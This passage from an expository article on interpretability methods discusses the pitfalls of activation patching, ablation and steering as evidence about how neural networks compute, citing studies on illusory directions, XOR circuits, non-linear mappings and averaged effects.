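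The two teams agree on more than the word "illusion" suggests. Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 and also found that patching the token's vector changed far more answers (70%) than patching the feed-forward layer (4%). They recommend testing any direction found this way on examples that were not used to find it. Makelov and colleagues had not done this in a second experiment, in which they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts.

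### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Even if a patch has none of these problems, its results may fit more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a very small network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check separately for the case where only the first input is 1 and the case where only the second is.

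The network had two hidden layers of three units, small enough to search exhaustively. The researchers found 85 circuits that gave the right answer for every input with the rest of the network deleted. They could label each circuit's units as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. They also searched for places where the network might implement each of two XOR algorithms, and found 159 placements that passed every patching test, including some for each algorithm.

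The larger number is weaker evidence against interventions than it seems, because the labels only had to agree with recorded activations. The 159 placements are more troubling because they had to predict the effects of patches. But the two counts are not directly comparable, since the second search covered only two of the 56 listed algorithms.

The problem may be less severe in networks trained on more tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic tasks at once, the number of explanations fell as they added tasks, up to about four. But the number of explanations rose steeply with network size, from a median of 38 labelled circuits with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Nobody can run such a search on a language model, so it is unclear which effect is stronger there.

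Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result about the mapping that links a network's activations to the steps of a proposed algorithm. If the mapping can be as complicated as we like, almost any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer keeps all the information about the input. A complicated mapping can then identify the input from the activations, calculate what the algorithm would do, and choose replacement activations that lead to the right output, so the mapping itself performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

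Sutter and colleagues tested whether Pythia models with random weights, which can't choose the right name, implement an algorithm for doing so. With a non-linear mapping between the algorithm and the model, 100% of patches produced the output that the algorithm predicted. A linear mapping came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and its success rate rose as the model improved at the task.

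Researchers usually defend the method by restricting the mapping, and most already allow only linear ones. Sutter and colleagues agree that this avoids the problem, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't store all of it that way. Sutter and colleagues also point out that the theorem guarantees only that a perfect mapping exists, not that researchers could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

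Testing on new inputs helps but is not enough, because the perfect scores on random networks were measured on examples not used in the search. A better control is to repeat the analysis on an untrained network, as Heap and colleagues did with sparse autoencoders.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

Researchers usually report an intervention's average effect over many prompts, which can hide prompts where the intervention has the opposite of the intended effect. For example, if steering raises the probability of the desired answer by 20 percentage points on 70% of prompts and lowers it by 10 points on the other 30%, the average is a gain of 11 points.

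*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal post, describes two real cases. In the first, a sparse autoencoder feature seemed important for choosing the right name, but the model used it only in sentences that mentioned the names in one order. In the second, the average effect of steering increased smoothly, but steering had the opposite effect on a significant fraction of examples.

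This problem is easier to detect in networks than in medicine, because researchers can run the same prompt with and without the intervention and measure the effect on each prompt. The post recommends reporting how much the effects vary as well as their average. Searching for subgroups that explain the variation is riskier, because someone who tries enough subgroups will find one that seems to explain it by chance. Any subgroup found this way needs to be tested on new prompts.

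### Sufficiency and necessity

"This component matters for the answer" can mean that the component is enough to produce the answer, or that the model can't produce the answer without it. Patching in each direction tests one of these claims. Pasting an activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run tests whether it is sufficient for "Paris", given everything else in the Colosseum run. Pasting the Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run tests whether the original activation was necessary. When the Colosseum prompt is a corrupted version of the Eiffel Tower prompt, researchers call these denoising and noising, respectively.

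The results can differ if two components, P and Q, carry information about the landmark:

| When the model answers "Paris" | Paste P from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run | Paste P from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run |
|---|---|---|
| If either P or Q indicates the Eiffel Tower | Changes to "Paris" | Still "Paris" |
| Only if both do | Still not "Paris" | No longer "Paris" |
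| If P does, whatever Q indicates | Changes to "Paris" | No longer "Paris" |

A researcher who tested only necessity or only sufficiency would miss P's role in one of the first two cases. Ablation tests necessity, so it can miss components that normally contribute a lot to the output if other components compensate for their removal. Steering tests sufficiency, and so does running a circuit with the rest of the network deleted.

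Patching both ways doesn't expose every error, though. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, patching the misleading direction from the run on 1 into the run on 5 gives the activations (3, −2, 5) and an output of 1, so the direction appears both sufficient and necessary. Patching units 1 and 2 separately has no effect, which reveals the error.

### What makes an intervention convincing

A good control changes the network by a similar amount without touching the supposed cause. As controls, Elazar and colleagues removed random directions from BERT's activations, and Şahin and colleagues excluded random tokens from the loss. The experiment that penalized attention between grammatically linked words had no such control. Training-time interventions also give the rest of the network much longer to compensate than a patch does.

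Researchers should also state which changes to the network their claim covers. Joshi and colleagues call this set of changes the intervention class. For example, "this head matters" is vague, but another team can check the claim that replacing the head's output with its output on random text lowers accuracy on these prompts. If that team instead sets the head's output to zero and gets a different result, it has tested a different intervention and hasn't necessarily refuted the claim.

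A broader claim needs support from methods with different weaknesses. If zero, mean and resample ablation give similar results, it is less likely that one odd replacement value caused them. But later components can compensate for all three kinds of ablation, so the researcher should also measure the direct effect.

The best test is to predict a result in advance for inputs on which the competing explanations disagree. Testing on more sentences from the same template may not be enough, as the mappings for random networks showed. XOR has only four possible inputs, and every candidate explanation gives the correct output for all of them, so the test there has to be predicting the results of new interventions.

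Recording a model never forces it into an unnatural state, as an intervention can, and it describes the model's ordinary behaviour accurately. But as the snow and fur networks showed, recordings may not reveal whether an activation affects the output. Wu and colleagues make the same point when they object to conclusions that Makelov and colleagues drew from the distribution of activations.

Observation alone leaves more room for competing explanations. Any explanation that fits both the records and the results of interventions also fits the records, so adding interventions can rule out explanations but not add any. Further interventions also exposed many of the errors above, such as patching a whole layer after patching one direction within it had seemed to work. Researchers still need recordings to plan and check their interventions, because they can't tell whether an altered activation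 is unnatural without knowing which activations the model normally produces.
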